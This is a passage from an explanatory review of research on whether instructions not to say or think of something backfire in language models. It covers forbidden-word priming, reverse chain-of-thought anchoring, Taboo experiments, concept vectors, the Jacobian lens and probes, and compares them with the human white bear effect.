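| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% |

Pressure measures how often the model would use the word without the prohibition. In the bottom row, that is at least 80 per cent of the time, and the prohibition roughly halved it, to 44 per cent. That is still a poor failure rate for such a simple instruction. In every row but the first, the rate of violations is below the lowest pressure in that row. By the waiter test, these prohibitions worked, though not well enough to rely on.

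### How often does naming the word raise its probability?

Averages could hide prompts on which the prohibition made the forbidden word more likely, so Rana compared the word's probability with and without the prohibition for each prompt. Rana calls an increase "priming" because the instruction acts as a cue for the word.

Priming occurred in 27.2 per cent of the 624 prompts on which the model gave the forbidden answer, and in 12.8 per cent of the 1,876 on which it didn't. In total, this was about 410 prompts, or one in six. Some of these rises in probability may be noise, since running the same prompt in a different batch can shift the model's probabilities slightly. The comparison also lacks a control prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it, so the mention alone could have caused the rises.

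In another 39.9 per cent of the failures, the prohibition lowered the probability of the forbidden answer by more than 10 percentage points, but the model gave that answer anyway. In the remaining third, the prohibition made little difference. Priming was the typical failure at low pressure, where violations were rare.

The first version of Rana's paper, from January 2026, gave priming a much larger role, attributing 87.5 per cent of failures to it, mainly because the model's attention went more to the forbidden word than to the words "do not". Rana later found several errors in the code and reran every experiment, so summaries that cite the 87.5 per cent figure are out of date. In the new version, Rana also checked for this attention pattern when the model obeyed. The pattern appeared in 89.6 per cent of failures and 92.6 per cent of successes, so it can't explain why the model fails.

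Rana also looked for the layers responsible for the difference between failure and success. Besides its attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward network, which processes each position in the text separately. Each part adds to or subtracts from the forbidden word's score, which the model then converts into a probability. On high-pressure prompts, the feed-forward network in the last layer added 12.4 to this score when the model failed and 9.7 when it succeeded. Attention in that layer subtracted 0.8 when the model failed and 1.2 when it succeeded. Without the prohibition, the two groups of prompts looked nearly the same.

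Rana tested whether these late layers cause the outcome by copying activations, one layer at a time, from a run without the prohibition into a run with it. Copying from the first 18 of the 28 layers changed almost nothing. On prompts where the model had obeyed, copying from the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38. This increase was bound to happen, because the last layer determines the answer and copying it recreates the result of the run without the prohibition.

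In the failures, copying activations from layers 20 to 25 lowered the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.15, so these layers contributed more to the word's probability with the prohibition than without it. However, Rana chose equal numbers of prompts from each of the five ranges of pressure, so low-pressure failures, where priming is typical, count for more in this test than in the full set.

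### "Do not reveal the answer"

Sometimes the forbidden content is a whole answer. Developers who want to train a model to reason often have good answers to questions but no record of the reasoning. They can show a model the question and the answer and have it write the missing steps. This is called reverse chain-of-thought generation. The model may work backwards, justifying the answer instead of deriving it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prohibition prevents this.

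The neutral prompt asked for reasoning that connects the question to the answer. A second prompt added the instruction "do not reveal the answer until the end", and a third reinforced it with threats. The alternative used a positive plan, in which the model first outlined the steps, giving each a label such as "plan", "infer" or "evaluate" and a short description, and then wrote the full reasoning from the outline.

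In the February 2026 version of their paper, Peng and colleagues reported that the prohibition reduced the overlap in wording between the reasoning and the answer, but increased the reasoning's hidden dependence on the answer, which they call anchoring. They explained this with Wegner's theory, arguing that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it.

They later withdrew part of this claim. One of their two measures of hidden dependence used how the model's uncertainty changed during the reasoning, and it turned out to depend heavily on the text's length and regularity. The other measured how much the reasoning helped predict the answer. When they repeated the analysis with a better baseline, the increase was no longer robust on the first measure and had disappeared on the second.

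The replacement measure is how much easier each next word of the reasoning is to predict when the answer is visible. If the uncertainty about the next word is 3 bits without the answer and 2 bits with it, the dependence at that point is 1 bit. The table shows the later results on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means more anchoring. The first three columns of figures are for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, and the last is for Qwen3-8B.

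| Prompt | Overlap in wording | How well the reasoning predicts the answer | How much the answer steers the reasoning | The same, on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 52.3 | 47.5 | 49.6 |
| Don't reveal the answer | 40.2 | 50.6 | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| Don't reveal it, with threats | 40.5 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 50.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 40.8 | 33.3 | 43.4 |

Unlike Mann and colleagues' experiment, this one controls for mentioning the answer, because the neutral prompt shows it to the model without forbidding anything. The prohibition made the answer steer the smaller model's reasoning more. But the increase was only about one point in the larger model, and two other prompts that told the smaller model to suppress the answer slightly reduced the steering. If monitoring for the forbidden answer were the cause, all of these prompts should have increased the steering.

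It is clearer that the prohibition failed than that it backfired. It barely changed even the overlap in wording, which is the easiest thing for a model to hide. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning written under each prompt. Training on reasoning from the prompt with threats raised the model's score on open-ended questions from 50.8 to 52.8, but lowered its score on longer conversations from 38.2 to 33.0. Training on reasoning from the outline prompt raised both scores, to 56.3 and 39.4.

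The outline worked better, but not necessarily because its wording was positive rather than negative. Writing an outline adds a stage to the task, and the outline had to describe each step without giving its result ("calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5"), which is also a restriction. A fairer test would have the model write an outline under the prohibition as well.

### Playing Taboo

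In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word for others to guess but can't use five related words listed on the card. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used 194 cards from the Italian version to compare three ways of keeping a model from using the forbidden words.

The first was a prompt that listed the words and forbade them, along with any word from the same root. The second blocked the words while the model was writing. In one form, the experimenters set the probability of matching tokens to zero from the start. In the other, they let the model write, checked each finished word, and made it go back and choose again if the word was forbidden.

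The third method altered the model's activations. The experimenters used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, to find the feature most strongly associated with each forbidden word. They then pushed the activations away from those features. The prompt didn't mention the forbidden words.

The table shows the percentage of descriptions that followed the rules. GPT-OSS-20B can write out its reasoning before it answers, so the experimenters tested it with and without this step.

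| Method | Gemma-3-4b | GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0 | 24.7 | 34.0 |
| Prohibition in the prompt | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
| Blocking tokens from the start | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 |
| Checking each finished word | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| Altering activations | 55.7 | not tested | not tested |

Gemma used the forbidden words far less often when the prompt prohibited them. One of the words appeared exactly as written on the card in 52.1 per cent of its descriptions without the prohibition and 2.6 per cent with it. The unrestricted prompt didn't name the forbidden words, so this comparison also lacks a mention control. That strengthens the result here, because naming the words should have made Gemma more likely to use them, and it still used them less.

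GPT-OSS-20B used an exact forbidden word in 16.0 per cent of its descriptions without reasoning and 1.0 per cent with it. The same model showed almost no rebound in Mann and colleagues' experiment, so a small rebound in next-word probability doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid forbidden words, at least when a description would naturally use them.

Blocking guarantees that the model can't use the words it covers, but it can cause other errors. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B gave away the word it was supposed to describe in 17.5 per cent of descriptions under blocking, compared with 3.1 per cent under the prohibition. The prompt didn't forbid this, so one more instruction might have prevented it. Blocking from the start can also remove too much. One card forbids the phrase "per la miseria", and because "per" and "la" are common Italian words, the method blocked 2,171 tokens, including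 ordinary prepositions and articles.

Altering activations was the least reliable method, and even its modest success may be partly illusory. Of the 29 descriptions from this method that people later tried to guess, 13 slipped from Italian into another language, most often English, French or Spanish, and text in another language avoids Italian words anyway.

### Can people still guess the word?

A description has to avoid the forbidden words and still let readers tell what it describes. Eight people tried to guess the words from the models' descriptions. They guessed correctly from 38.1 per cent of the descriptions written under blocking, 31.0 per cent of those written with altered activations and 23.4 per cent of those written under the prohibition.

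Candussio and colleagues suggest that a prohibition in the prompt makes the models overcautious, while blocking forces them to find a precise paraphrase. The evidence is weak. The percentages correspond to 24 correct guesses out of 63 under blocking and 15 out of 64 under the prohibition. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 100.

The gap between models and people is much clearer. People guessed 85 per cent of the words that other people had described carefully in writing, and 95 per cent of those described spontaneously. But the spontaneous speakers were less careful about the rules, and about 18 per cent of their descriptions contained a forbidden word or a related form. Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning broke this rule less often than the spontaneous speakers, though the speakers played the game better.

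### Should prompts say what to do instead?

Rana suggests not naming the forbidden word, for example by ruling out "any cities" instead of "Paris", or by asking for general geographic terms. This should help when naming the word raises its probability, but Rana didn't test it. It can't help much when the word is the obvious answer. For important uses, Rana recommends checking the output.

*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends stating the goal before listing mistakes to avoid, the same advice coaches give golfers. "Do not make the answer verbose" doesn't specify a length, while a request for three bullet points of under twenty words each does, so the result can be checked. The tutorial reserves prohibitions for firm limits, such as not inventing citations, exposing private data or deleting files without confirmation. But even its sample instruction for a short answer ends by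 prohibiting a preamble and a summary.

The instruction in this example may work better because it is specific rather than because it is positive. "Do not write more than sixty words" is negative but just as easy to check, and "be brief" is positive but vague.

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compares different wordings of the same instruction to produce an exact count of something, which helps separate the effect of negative wording from the effects of length and word order. One wording with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with the plain positive wording, but another hardly lowered it at all. In a further test on nine models, making the positive instruction longer lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and moving the target later in the sentence lowered it by 18.2. Compliance with the worst "avoid" wording was only 2.9 points lower than with a positive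 wording that put the target at the end.

A negative instruction is often longer than a positive one and puts the important part later, so people who compare the two may blame the word "avoid" for an effect caused by length or position. For now, the safest advice is to ask for the desired result briefly, specifically and early. There is little reason to leave out a prohibition that matters, since prohibitions greatly reduced the use of forbidden words in both Rana's experiment and the Taboo experiment.

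### Do the results apply to frontier models?

Three of the four main studies needed access to a model's activations or control over its choice of tokens, and all four measured the effects of prohibitions on models that anyone can download. Most of these models are small. Rana tested one with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Peng and colleagues measured anchoring in models with 4 and 8 billion, and the largest models in the other two studies had about 20 billion. Candussio and colleagues used two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only to write descriptions of ten words, and scored the descriptions by how easily other models could guess the words from them. They don't report how often the commercial models broke the rules.

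The failure rates therefore shouldn't be applied to current frontier models. Reasoning sharply reduced GPT-OSS-20B's violations, so a larger model that reasons before answering may rarely use a forbidden word. Rana's link between pressure and violations could still hold at a lower overall rate, since the most obvious answer should be the hardest to avoid in any model. An experimenter could test this without access to activations by asking a commercial model each question many times, first without the prohibition to count how often it gives the obvious answer, then with the prohibition and with a mention control.

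## What happens inside a language model told not to think of something?

A language model that never writes a forbidden word may still represent it in its activations. Researchers can test this more directly than in people, because they can record every number a model computes while it writes. But no single number stands for a concept such as "aquarium", so they need a method to find concepts in the activations. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 used concept vectors, probes and the newer Jacobian lens. These methods measure different things, which partly explains why they give different impressions of how much of a forbidden concept remains.

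### Copying a sentence without thinking about aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told nine of Anthropic's Claude models to copy a sentence and, while writing it, either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums".

To look for aquariums in the activations, Lindsey first made a concept vector, a list of numbers that represents the concept:

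*v*(aquariums) = *a*(aquariums) – average of *a*(other words)

Here *a*(aquariums) is the model's activation just before it answers the prompt "Tell me about aquariums." The average is over activations from the same prompt with other words in place of "aquariums". Subtracting it removes what all these prompts have in common, such as being requests for information. Lindsey made vectors for 50 random words and found that adding one strongly enough to a model's activations pushed its answers towards the corresponding word.

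The next step was to compare the vector with the activations at each token of the copied sentence, using cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *v*) = (*a* · *v*) / (|*a*| |*v*|)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their size. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the concept vector is (3, 4). An activation of (4, 3) has a similarity of 24 / 25, or 0.96, so the concept is strongly present. An activation of (4, –3) has a similarity of 0. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

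When the prompt said to think about aquariums, Claude Opus 4.1 represented them strongly while writing the unrelated sentence, especially at certain tokens. The representation was much weaker, but still slightly above zero, when the prompt said not to think about them. Its strength varied considerably between words and sentences, but all the models showed the same basic difference.

Incentives worked much like instructions. The representation of aquariums was stronger when the prompt promised a reward for thinking about them than when it threatened punishment for doing so. Neither prompt contains "don't", so that word alone can't explain the difference.

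Lindsey also tried prompts that mention the word without telling the model what to do with it, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The positive and negative versions differed much less than the instructions did, or not at all. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the prompt gives the model a reason to think about the word, rather than on whether the statement is positive or negative.

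These statements could also serve as a control for the effect of mentioning a word. If "don't think about aquariums" left a stronger trace than "I often think about aquariums", the prohibition would have backfired. But Lindsey used the statements only to compare positive with negative wordings, so the small trace under "don't think" may come from naming the word.

The vector may also partly measure readiness to talk about aquariums, rather than "thinking" about them, because it comes from a moment when the model is about to talk about them. Lindsey suspects that the model uses much the same mechanisms to process an instruction to think about a word as it does an instruction to speak about it.

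### Fourteen open models

A replication in July 2026 ran the same test on 14 models that anyone can download, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The researchers used Lindsey's words and sentences, but they supplied the copied sentence themselves and recorded the activations as the model processed it.

The researchers also used a stricter baseline, because the similarity between an activation and a concept vector is rarely exactly zero, and a value slightly above zero may mean nothing. They compared each word with words that the prompt never mentioned, such as "umbrella" and "kaleidoscope", and used the range that covered 95 per cent of those words' similarities as the baseline.

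In every model, the word was above this range when the model was told to think about it. When the model was told not to, the word was near the baseline and often slightly above it. The difference between the two conditions usually appeared in the second half of the layers. As in the Claude models, incentives produced a somewhat smaller difference than instructions, and statements that only mentioned the word produced a much smaller one.

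To compare models of different sizes, the researchers measured each word's gap between "think" and "don't think" at the layer where the gap was widest. They then divided it by how much the gap varied between sentences. They found no clear trend with size in Qwen3 or Gemma 3, though each family had too few models to rule out a trend.

The instruction to think about a word did not make the models output it. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models gave a high probability to the correct sentence under both instructions, except at its last token, where they often predicted that the text would continue.

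In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the word faded to the level of unrelated words by the final layer, even when the prompt said to think about it. Lindsey suggests that as a model becomes confident about the next token, that token may obscure everything else. If so, the word should fade later when the model becomes confident later. The replication found only weak support for this, with a reliable link in two models and none in the others. The fading was clearest in the two largest Qwen3 models, but some words also faded in a smaller one.

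### The words a model is ready to say

A concept vector can only detect a concept that the researcher chose in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that searches for every token in a model's vocabulary.

A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a calculation changes when someone slightly changes each input. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how small changes to the activations in one layer affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand texts, because a change might make the model say "bridge" in one text for reasons that apply nowhere else. For any new activation *h*, the lens then gives a probability for each token:

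lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

*J* is the averaged table, and *W* is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are the words this activation would tend to make the model say, now or later, if the occasion arose.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" in the activations with the direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". The representations that the lens shows can therefore affect what a model says.

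They then had the model copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. Other layers showed words for the mental task, such as "imagine" and "thinking". In the last few layers, the lens showed the rest of "crookedly", which the model was about to write.

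Over many such trials, Gurnee and colleagues compared instructions to think about something, instructions to ignore it, and prompts with neither. The target appeared in a substantial share of trials with the instruction to think about it, sometimes but much less often with the instruction to ignore it, and almost never with neither.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the white bear effect, because telling the model to ignore a concept made it appear more often than giving no instruction did. But the prompts without an instruction didn't ask the model to do anything with the concept. They report that merely mentioning a concept can make it appear almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it. The instruction to ignore the concept made it appear much less than a request to focus on it did, so it probably also made it appear less than a mere mention would. By that comparison, the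 instruction worked, though imperfectly.

Telling the model "Don't think about X" reduced the concept's presence less than telling it to ignore X. The replication with open models included similar wordings but measured their effect with concept vectors. These wordings gave no more control than Lindsey's original instructions, so the advantage of "ignore" may depend on the method or the model.

### "Damn"

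In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, an earlier version trained only to continue text, before the training that turns it into an assistant. Each model had to copy a fixed sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about one of 40 concepts. Thirty were famous names, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the rest were common nouns. Both copied the sentence perfectly every time.

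By this measure, suppression failed in nearly every trial in both versions of the model, since the forbidden concept reached the top five words in the lens at some point. But the concept also did so in nearly every trial when the model was told to think about it, so the experiment can't show whether the prohibition made the concept weaker or stronger.

The other words in the lens did differ. When the instruction was not to think about the concept, a word beginning with "fail" reached the top five in 93 per cent of the assistant's trials, and "damn" in 82 per cent. In the base model, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

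Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a sign that the assistant registers its own failure to suppress the concept. They call this more speculative than their other findings because the words may be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. Suppression failed in nearly every trial, so there were almost no successes for comparison.

A simpler possibility is that models have learned from text that people who try not to think of something usually fail. The lens shows words a model is ready to output, and "damn, I thought of it" is a natural response in that situation. The later training may strengthen this response by teaching the model to answer instructions in the first person. Gurnee and colleagues could test this by keeping the instruction but removing the forbidden concept from the activations. If "damn" and "fail" still appeared, they would not be evidence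 that the model had detected the concept.

The forbidden concept appeared in nearly all of Gurnee and colleagues' trials but stayed near the baseline in the replication with open models. One reason is that the replication averaged over the whole sentence, while Gurnee and colleagues counted a trial if the concept appeared even once, at any token in any of a wide range of layers. A concept that appears briefly at one token can easily disappear in an average. The methods also measure different parts of the activations. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the part of a concept vector that the lens could read typically made up only 6 to 7 per cent of its variance.

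### Probing for a forbidden white bear

The probe experiments come from *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, by Rebecca Ramnauth and Brian Scassellati, published in May 2026. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B. They chose 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, and wrote 136 basic prompts in which a concept might naturally come up. They then gave each prompt five different endings.

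| Condition | Added to "Describe an arctic environment" | Outputs that name the concept | Similarity in meaning to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Requested | "Include white bear in the description" | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Forbidden | "Do not mention white bear" | 0% | 0.284 |
| Forbidden by description | "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions" | 0% | 0.282 |
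| Unrelated prohibition | "Do not mention flowers" | 12.3% | 0.299 |

Ramnauth and Scassellati call the second condition "direct mention", but in it they ask the model for the concept. The condition is therefore closer to Lindsey's instruction to think about aquariums than to a neutral control that only mentions the concept.

They trained a probe for each concept on the activations from sentences with and without it. For white bears, one sentence has a polar bear standing near an ice shelf, and another has a seal resting on a frozen shore. The training also included harder cases, such as an unnamed predator searching near the shoreline. The probe gives each activation a score between 0 and 1:

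score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, *h* is the activation, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. A high score means the activation resembles those from sentences about the concept. Given one example with the concept and one without, the probes scored the one with the concept higher about 86 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on which tokens they read.

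The next table shows the average scores when the probes read the tokens associated with the concept.

| Layer | Absent | Forbidden | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| 8 | 0.157 | 0.816 | 0.883 |
| 16 | 0.260 | 0.829 | 0.895 |
| 24 | 0.224 | 0.854 | 0.881 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

In most layers, the concept was easiest to detect when the prompt requested it, slightly harder when the prompt forbade it, and much harder when the prompt didn't mention it. Ramnauth and Scassellati found the same order in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT when the prohibition described the concept instead of naming it. In Llama, the average scores were 0.77 for a request, 0.55 for a prohibition by description, and 0.14 with no mention.

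They conclude that the concept persists inside the model even when the model avoids the word. They don't claim to have found the full white bear effect, because forbidding a concept did not consistently make it more detectable than requesting it.

One measurement does look like that effect. When the probes read only the last token, the score in layer 3 was 0.667 after a prohibition and 0.366 after a request, which was no higher than with no mention (0.389). But word order may explain this. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, and "Include white bear in the description" does not. Early layers may not yet have carried much information from "bear" to the end of the longer sentence. "In the description, include white bear" would be a fairer comparison because it also ends with the concept.

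### What can a probe show?

The first row of the probe table shows a basic problem with the probes, which were detecting the words "white bear" in the prompt. Layer 0 contains the model's input before any layer has processed it, so it can't yet reflect whether the prompt forbids or requests the concept. The probes still gave a score of 0.802 there in both conditions.

Reading the activations at all the prompt's tokens has the same weakness, because "white bear" is among them. A prohibition that describes the bear without naming it avoids this, but the probe may still detect the concept from a description such as "large white arctic mammal". To show that the prohibition itself keeps the concept active, Ramnauth and Scassellati would need to compare it with a prompt that mentions or describes the bear neutrally. They could also read the activations only while the model writes its answer, as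 Lindsey did with the copied sentence, though attention can still carry information about the bear from the prompt into those activations.

Even if a probe detects a concept while a model is answering, the model may not be using it. Gurnee and colleagues give an example using the Jacobian lens. They showed Claude a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or to continue the passage. They then replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude now answered "French" when asked to name the language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

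A concept may also influence what a model writes without appearing in the lens. When the model continued a passage of fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no line length appeared in the lens. The number did appear when the model was asked how long the line was.

Ramnauth and Scassellati measured how close the meaning of models' outputs was to a forbidden concept. Outputs were slightly closer when the prompt forbade the concept than when it didn't mention it (*d* = 0.23). If the differences follow a bell curve, the output under the prohibition would be closer in about 59 per cent of matched pairs, against 50 per cent by chance. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

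This drift may have little to do with the forbidden concept. On average across concepts, outputs were closer in meaning to a concept when the prompt forbade something unrelated, such as flowers, than when it forbade the concept itself. The difference was small but reliable (p = .001). Perhaps any added restriction changes the style or content of the answer in ways that raise the similarity score.

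The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded from the analysis any outputs that broke the prohibition. Outputs under the unrelated prohibition could still contain the concept's name, which would raise their similarity. Outputs from the prompts that didn't mention the concept could contain it too, so the exclusion may also have made the drift look smaller than it was.

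The 0 per cent in the first table may also be too low. The researchers analysed 408 outputs in each of the conditions without a relevant prohibition, but only 375 where the prompt forbade the concept by name. If all 33 missing outputs broke the prohibition, the true rate would be about 8 per cent. That is still far below the 48.3 per cent for requests, but not much below the 10 per cent for prompts that never mentioned the concept.

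To find out whether a forbidden concept affects the output, researchers have to alter the model's representation of it and check whether the output changes. Gurnee and colleagues report that in one such task, the model needed the directions that the lens reads in earlier layers in order to avoid mentioning a concept, but not in order to name it. Naming it required the directions in later layers. A concept that stays active in earlier layers may therefore help the model follow the instruction rather than undermine it, though one task isn't enough to establish this.

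### Attention tagging or self-control?

Lindsey proposes a simple mechanism, which we can call attention tagging, to explain how an instruction changes the activations in the copying experiments. Some attention heads probably carry information forward from earlier text fairly indiscriminately, so a trace of "aquariums" reaches the copied sentence whatever the instruction. As it processes the prompt, the model may also mark parts of the text as more or less worth attending to. Telling the model to think about aquariums would strengthen this mark, and telling it not to would weaken it.

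Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives "aquariums" 10 per cent of its attention after "think" and 2 per cent after "don't think". The head then carries five times as much of the word into the copied sentence after "think", but it still carries some after "don't think". The model doesn't have to check what it is representing or correct anything while it writes. Lindsey suspects that models developed this mechanism because people often ask them to talk about a particular topic, and that "think about" uses it too.

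Deliberate self-control would require more, because the model would have to detect that its own activations represent aquariums and then weaken that representation because of the instruction. This is closer to what a person does when they notice they are thinking of the white bear and turn to something else.

The replication favours tagging, because even models with fewer than a billion parameters showed the difference between "think" and "don't think", and such small models are unlikely to monitor their own activations. Much larger models could use a different mechanism, but there was no clear trend with size to suggest that they do.

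In another experiment, Lindsey added concept vectors to the models' activations and asked whether they detected an "injected thought". Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, noticed the concept and named it correctly only about 20 per cent of the time. The base models did no better than false alarms would explain. Yet the difference between "think" and "don't think" appeared in every Claude model, so it probably doesn't depend on being able to notice and report a concept. A model might still register something without being able to report it.

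The effect of rewards and punishments is harder to interpret. The model has to infer that a promised reward is a reason to think about aquariums, which may look like self-control, but it could make that inference while processing the prompt and then tag the word accordingly. "Damn" is the most suggestive evidence for self-control because it could mean that the assistant notices the forbidden concept, though noticing a concept would not show that the model can reduce it.

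Nobody has yet identified the heads that do the tagging in these experiments, but Ramnauth and Scassellati measured how much attention heads gave to the concept's name. On average, the heads gave the name slightly less attention when the prompt forbade the concept than when it requested it, as tagging predicts. But some heads in the middle layers gave it more. The largest increase was in a layer 14 head, whose share of attention on the name was about 7 percentage points higher under the prohibition.

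These heads might monitor for the forbidden concept or just respond to differences in word order between the two prompts. The comparison with an unrelated prohibition could help separate these explanations, but it had only seven cases and showed no reliable difference in average attention. Some individual heads differed, with p-values of about .004 to .02, but Llama has more than 1,000 heads, so chance alone would produce several results like these. Mann and colleagues also found a few heads that promote a forbidden word, but without a mention control they couldn't link those heads to the prohibition.

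A better test would use Lindsey's injection method. Researchers could tell a model not to think about aquariums, let it start copying the sentence, and then add the aquarium vector to its activations. They would compare how quickly the added concept fades with how quickly it fades when the prompt mentions aquariums neutrally. Attention tagging controls how much of the word comes from the prompt, so it should do little to remove a concept added directly to the activations. If the concept faded faster under the prohibition, the model would have to be detecting and reducing it somehow.

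## How far does the comparison between people and language models hold?

Four papers on language models compare their results with Wegner's, but they make different claims. Mann and colleagues say that models display ironic rebound. Peng and colleagues propose a cause, arguing that a model told not to reveal an answer probably checks each new token against it, and that this checking increases the answer's influence on the reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* claims only a parallel with the white bear effect. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* reports that forbidden concepts persist inside a model, but does not claim the full effect.

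Mann and colleagues take the comparison furthest by suggesting that models with finer representations of meaning are less able to keep a concept suppressed. They measured how differently each model rated neutral and negative continuations about the same concept, and a larger difference went with a longer-lasting rebound (a correlation of about .44). But if each of the nine models counts as one data point, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in four.

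### What would a true ironic effect look like?

A prohibition does two things at once, because it names the target and forbids it. A mention control lets us separate the two:

forbidden – absent = (mentioned – absent) + (forbidden – mentioned)

An instruction not to think of a concept both names the concept and forbids it, and these two effects can be measured separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept shows up in a model's activations in 5 per cent of trials when the prompt doesn't mention it, 60 per cent when the prompt mentions it without forbidding it, and 40 per cent when the prompt forbids it. Naming the concept then adds 55 points, and forbidding it takes away 20. Forbidding backfires only if the concept shows up more often when it is forbidden than when it is just mentioned.

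Ramnauth and Scassellati state this test, but their "mentioned" prompt asked the model to include the concept. This makes the test stricter, because a request should make a concept more active than a bare mention. If the figures were 80 per cent for a request, 60 for a bare mention and 70 for a prohibition, forbidding the concept would have backfired, but comparing the prohibition with the request would not show this.

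In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues include a bare mention and try five to eight wordings of each kind of prompt. When the target was a concept or the answer to a sum, it appeared in the lens about as often after "whatever you do, do not think about X" as after a bare mention. It appeared much less often, in every model they tested, when the prompt said that X was irrelevant to the task. They call the first result a white bear effect, but by the waiter test, telling the model not to think about X made no difference, while telling it that X was irrelevant worked.

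This comparison may not have been sensitive enough to show a reversal. Gurnee and colleagues counted a trial if the target ranked first in the lens at any token in any layer. Merely mentioning the target met this criterion in most trials, and even telling the model to concentrate on it raised the rate only modestly. A prohibition could therefore have doubled the number of tokens at which the target appeared while leaving the count almost unchanged.

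Much of the human evidence is inconclusive by the same standard, because the 1987 experiments, Wegner and Erber's experiments and the 2020 meta-analysis all compared suppression with concentration, much as Ramnauth and Scassellati did. By that stricter test, the target is stronger overall after a request to think of it than after an instruction not to, both in models and in people without mental load.

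Human studies with a mention control, such as those by Clark and colleagues and by Slepian and colleagues, have conflicting results. Asking whether models show "the" white bear effect is therefore too simple, because people don't reliably show it under all conditions.

### Where do people and models differ?

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the instruction during the task? | In memory, unless it stays in sight | In the prompt throughout |
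| Is there a separate monitor? | Wegner proposed one, and the evidence is mixed | No experiment has established one |
| What counts as load? | A second task, time pressure or stress | Usually extra text, sometimes a second mental task |
| Does effort run out? | Yes, for example with fatigue or lack of sleep | No, though an instruction can lose influence in a long text |
| What happens when the ban ends? | A small and inconsistent rebound | The main experiments haven't tested it |
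| What is the usual comparison? | People told to think of the target | Prompts that don't mention the target |

A person has to keep the white bear instruction in memory, whereas a model can consult the prompt at every step. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that all earlier tokens, however far back, are equally available to a model's attention. (Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired much of Gurnee and colleagues' work.)

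A model is therefore more like a person who has a card in front of them that reads "don't think of a white bear". We would expect to find some trace of the bear in that person's brain, and the trace wouldn't show that their self-control had failed. Experimenters could make the comparison fairer by giving people such a card, or by blocking a model's attention to the forbidden word once the model has processed the prompt, although later tokens in the prompt might still carry information about the word.

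A model doesn't necessarily use all the information available to it. Mann and colleagues cite earlier research in which models struggled to retrieve information from the middle of a long text. Dehaene and colleagues describe preliminary results from a task in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river". Removing the representations read by the Jacobian lens impaired the model when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. Models may therefore need an active representation to bridge a gap, as people do.

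There is little evidence for a separate monitor in models. Peng and colleagues sorted the reasoning from each prompt into four zones. In the zone they call "Monitor", the answer strongly influences the reasoning, but the reasoning reveals little of the answer. This zone held 26.9 per cent of the reasoning with the neutral prompt, 29.7 per cent with the prohibition and 30.3 per cent with threats.

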